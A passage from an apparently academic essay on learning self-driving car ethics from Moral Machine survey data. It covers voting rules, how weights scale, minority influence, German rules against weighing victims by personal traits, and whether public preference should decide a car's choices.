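They prove that most familiar voting rules would pick the same outcome in step 4, but the proof is about an imaginary electorate whose members all have the average weights and differ only by random noise. Step 3 had already removed the real disagreements between visitors, so the proof doesn't show that the choice of voting rule hardly matters when those disagreements are included.

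To see how much the averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with the result of a vote among the visitors' individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of test cases with two outcomes and in 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging works when most people agree, as they often do on this website, but weaker evidence that it works in disputed cases, where the method matters most. The individual models are also rough, since visitors gave only about 14 answers each. In simulations with ten features, 30 answers per voter produced the right winner only 84% of the time.

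### Three voters, three methods

Two people slightly prefer that a car swerve, and a third strongly prefers that it stay on course. Swerving has a utility 0.4 higher than staying on course for each of the first two, and 1.2 lower for the third. A majority vote favors swerving, but the average difference in utility is (0.4 + 0.4 − 1.2) / 3 = −0.13, so maximizing average utility means staying on course.

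A third method averages the three people's *probabilities* of voting to swerve. The logistic rule gives 60%, 60% and 23%, which average 48%, so staying wins narrowly. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if all three people answer more consistently, which multiplies their utilities by five.

| Method | Differences of 0.4, 0.4 and −1.2 | Differences of 2, 2 and −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of preferred options | Swerve (2 to 1) | Swerve (2 to 1) |
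| Average utility | Stay (−0.13) | Stay (−0.67) |
| Average probability of voting to swerve | Stay (48%) | Swerve (59%) |

If the third person really has three times as much at stake as each of the others, there is a good case for letting that person win. But the fitted numbers don't show this, because they only compare each person's preferences with that person's other preferences, and nothing in the data puts different people on a common scale.

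### Consistent people get more say

In a logistic model, the utility difference between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Someone who chooses to swerve nine times out of ten has a utility difference of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 in favor of swerving. Someone who chooses to stay six times out of ten has a difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favor of staying. If we add utilities across people, the first person outweighs five people like the second.

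The first person may care more, or may just answer more carefully. Adding up people's utilities also tends to give less weight to those who struggle with a decision, since their answers vary more.

Noothigattu and colleagues warn against a related mistake in other work. They point out that a 0.9 probability of people preferring a young patient to an old one doesn't mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. But their model assumes the same amount of noise for every voter, so more consistent voters get larger weights. With 14 answers per voter and 23 features, some set of weights will usually fit all of a voter's answers, and doubling those weights fits even better. Their fitting formula doesn't limit the size of the weights, so a voter's influence may depend partly on when the program stops searching. Kim and colleagues' model is less prone to this problem because it pulls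 extreme weights toward the group norm.

One remedy is to rescale everyone's weights to the same size. This gives careless respondents as much influence as careful ones, but it also gives people with weak preferences as much influence as people with strong ones. Repeated questions or response times could help to distinguish carelessness from weak preferences, but they wouldn't show whether one person's strong preference is as strong as another's.

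### What a minority gets

Rescaling doesn't guarantee a minority its share of influence either. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups, each with uniform views. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one, average the arrows in proportion to the groups' sizes, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. By their formulas, a minority of 30% would do as follows:

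| Angle between the two arrows | Cases in which the groups disagree | Disagreements the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The more the groups disagree, the smaller the minority's share of wins.

The majority can do better still by exaggerating. In the 90° case, if it reports weights tilted about 25° further away from the minority's, the average exactly matches its true preference and it wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group wants to change its report. Real groups are less uniform, and a majority would have to coordinate. But a public website is also open to simpler manipulation, and *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists voting several times as one form that such a system needs to prevent.

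Feffer and colleagues discuss drawing one person at random and following that person's weights. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. However, two identical accidents could end differently because of the draw, which would be hard to explain to a victim's family. Another option is to use the median of people's weights, which is harder to manipulate than the average because exaggerating an already extreme position doesn't move the median.

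*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps each person's model separate and applies voting rules designed to treat minorities fairly over a series of decisions. In its tests on Moral Machine data, a single combined model performed much like ordinary approval voting, which suggests that the combined model is biased towards majority opinion. Balancing decisions over time works well when a group of friends repeatedly chooses restaurants, but people who die in one road accident gain nothing from a fair balance across the others.

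### Who voted, and for what

Even a fair voting method needs a representative sample of voters. Among the Moral Machine visitors who gave their demographic details, 27% were women, and most had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the US population in age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference about passengers and pedestrians. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics had little effect on the American results, but reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who choose to visit such a website and people who don't.

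Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, so if every respondent counts equally, the country with the largest sample has over 4,400 times the influence of the one with the smallest. Countries could instead be weighted equally or by population, but the data can't show which weighting is fair.

The countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. *Universals and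 variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), a separate study of 70,000 responses to three sacrificial dilemmas, again found a shared pattern that varied in strength.

Even when two countries share a preference, a difference in its strength can reverse a decision. Suppose people in one country value a child as much as 2.5 elderly people, and people in another as much as 1.5. Both would save one child over one elderly person. But if the choice is between one child and two elderly people, a car using the first country's weights would save the child, and a car using the second country's would save the two elderly people.

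Some of the national differences correlate with social conditions. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents more strongly preferred sparing executives over homeless people. In countries with weaker legal institutions, they were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car that learned from people in a very unequal country would protect rich pedestrians more because of that inequality.

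Preferences can also have more temporary causes. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports that Japanese respondents favoured prioritising pedestrians much more strongly than British respondents did. Its possible explanations include communitarian values, lower car ownership and recent news about accidents involving elderly drivers. A car that acted on the average preference would not distinguish between these causes.

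This is why gender, fitness and status are contested inputs. Awad and colleagues included them to find out what people prefer, and say in their supplement that they don't endorse valuing some humans above others or building cars that discriminate on these grounds. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, which compares 51,122 respondents' answers with several ethical theories, leaves these attributes out because the theories don't distinguish between people on that basis.

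Leaving contested features out of a model can distort its other weights. If a respondent favours women and the model has no weight for *female*, its weight for *pregnant* may reflect part of that preference. It is probably safer to estimate the contested weights along with the others, then set them to zero before the car uses the model.

### Rules that forbid the comparison

Germany started from rules instead of a survey. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from two carmakers. Its rules agree with the Moral Machine's visitors on some points and contradict them on others:

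| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | The commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Strongly favour humans | Put human life first |
| More lives or fewer | Strongly favour more | Allow that general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
| Young or old | Strongly favour the young | Forbid the distinction |
| Women or men, fit or unfit | Favour women and the fit, less strongly | Forbid the distinction |

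The commission also forbids offsetting victims against one another, which seems to conflict with programming a car to reduce injuries. One way to reconcile the two is to allow a general policy that reduces everybody's risk, because the programmer doesn't know in advance who will be harmed and so singles no one out, but to forbid the car from comparing the particular people in front of it.

The commission doubts that anyone can program the hardest choices in an ethically unquestionable way. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable in the circumstances. The commission argues that such a judgment, made afterwards about one emergency, is hard to turn into a general instruction written beforehand. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) explains a further objection, based on human dignity, that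 permitting algorithms to make life-and-death decisions could look like approval of the idea that human lives differ in value.

Germany's autonomous driving act, the *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren*, took up part of this in 2021. The federal government proposed it to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. The act requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. This rules out a learned weight on *old* or *female*, no matter how many people share it. The wording leaves open whether five people count for more than one. A separate 2022 ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, governs how such vehicles get approval and operate in defined areas, and an act of May 2026 amended it.

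Noothigattu and colleagues propose combining rules with votes by adding ethical and legal principles over time and using the weights learned from votes only where those principles don't determine the choice. Under the German rules, the weights would rarely be used to choose between victims based on who they are.

### The missing premise

The argument from the survey to the car has three steps:

1. Most people want self-driving cars to spare children rather than old people.
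2. A self-driving car should do what most people want.
3. So a self-driving car should spare children rather than old people.

The Moral Machine provides evidence for only the first step, and a larger or more representative survey would have the same limit. The second step is a moral claim that needs a separate argument.

One reason to act on the public's values is legitimacy. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about the kind of dilemma a self-driving car might face, and the people who share the road with these cars have a better claim to decide than a few engineers do. This is a strong reason to give the public a say, but that usually involves debate, stated reasons and a way to appeal, and visitors to the Moral Machine get none of these. A project that Noothigattu and colleagues describe comes closer. In Pittsburgh, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of a charity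 called 412 Food Rescue helped to design a rule for distributing donated food. They knew the problem well and were affected by the results.

Another defence is that a crowd may judge better than its members. Noothigattu and colleagues quote the suggestion that individuals' odd moral mistakes will cancel out when their judgements are combined. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Adding voters therefore reduces the effect of independent errors but strengthens the effect of shared ones. Homeless people, for instance, are few and probably rare among the website's visitors, so they have little chance of outvoting a prejudice against them.

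Awad and colleagues rely more on public acceptance. People won't buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' rules repugnant. If the cars are safer than human drivers, rejecting them will mean more deaths. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the day a car sacrifices a child, and say that policymakers who give children no special status must be ready to explain why. Public opinion is therefore worth knowing even when it is wrong. But that doesn't make it the standard for choosing rules, and Awad and colleagues say policymakers need not follow it. If buyers were prejudiced enough, the same reasoning would favour a prejudiced rule.

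The most promising defence treats people's judgments as evidence about what is right. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* extends reflective equilibrium to public attitudes, including the Moral Machine's results. The missing premise would then be that a car should do what people would want *after reflection*, which is much easier to accept. But a quick click on a website is weak evidence of what people would want after reflection. According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, such studies can show where intuition conflicts with moral theory or regulation, but they don't provide a blueprint for cars. To get better evidence, researchers could show respondents the German ban on age distinctions, with the arguments on both sides, and see how many still wanted to spare the child.

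A moral relativist might say that the premise needs no further defence, because a society's beliefs determine what is right there. *The Relativistic Car* explains that if one culture believes an act is right and another believes it is wrong, relativism implies that each is correct for its own members. A universalist has to say that one of them is mistaken. Relativism would let a car change its weights at the border, but it leaves open whose beliefs count when a tourist steps into the road, or when a city disagrees with the rest of its country.

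### Do real cars face these choices?

Critics also object that these dilemmas are artificial, since a real car can't be sure who will die or who everyone is. It would have trouble, for example, identifying an executive by appearance. In 2017, the German commission wrote that technology with enough information to compare the harms reliably did not yet exist, at least not in the form that textbook cases assume.

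Nobody knows how often such dilemmas happen. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die can't report one, and survivors may not realise they had a choice. They argue that society needs to agree on a rule however rare the cases are. That is true, but for very rare cases a simple rule such as "brake hard and stay in your lane" might be enough, and it doesn't require anyone's moral weights.

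Weights matter more in ordinary driving, where a car constantly distributes small risks. Suppose that giving a cyclist more room raises the passenger's risk of death by 1 in 10 million and lowers the cyclist's by 3 in 10 million. A car that values its passenger more than three times as much as a cyclist won't move over. Over 100 million such encounters, not moving over would on average save 10 passengers and kill 30 more cyclists, although no single encounter looks like a dilemma. The Moral Machine's visitors judged cases in which deaths were certain, and their answers may not carry over to small risks like these.

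### Choosing whom the car values

A car that learned as a child does in the 2017 theory would face the same problems if it valued everyone equally, because external alignment, which averages other people's weights, would then be identical to Noothigattu and colleagues' third step.

If an agent values people unequally, somebody has to choose the proportions. Suppose a car's owner wants a weight of 0.9 on protecting passengers and nine pedestrians want 0.1 each. If the car values all ten people equally, it averages their preferences to 0.18. If the manufacturer makes it value the owner nine times as much as each pedestrian, the average is 0.5. Someone would also have to choose between the agents that learned generosity from two groups of cooks if both groups used the same kitchen.

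Even if the car forms its own attachments, its designers still influence whose values it acts on. They would have to supply its starting weights, which affect whom it comes to value. They would also decide whom it encounters most often, which for a private car would be its owner. If the car is given a moral exemplar to admire, somebody has to choose the exemplar.

Children face a version of this problem, since they don't choose their parents. But a child's family shapes only one person, who will meet other influences and may later reject what she learned. A manufacturer can install the same attachments in a million cars, and the pedestrians who encounter them have no say in whom those cars value.
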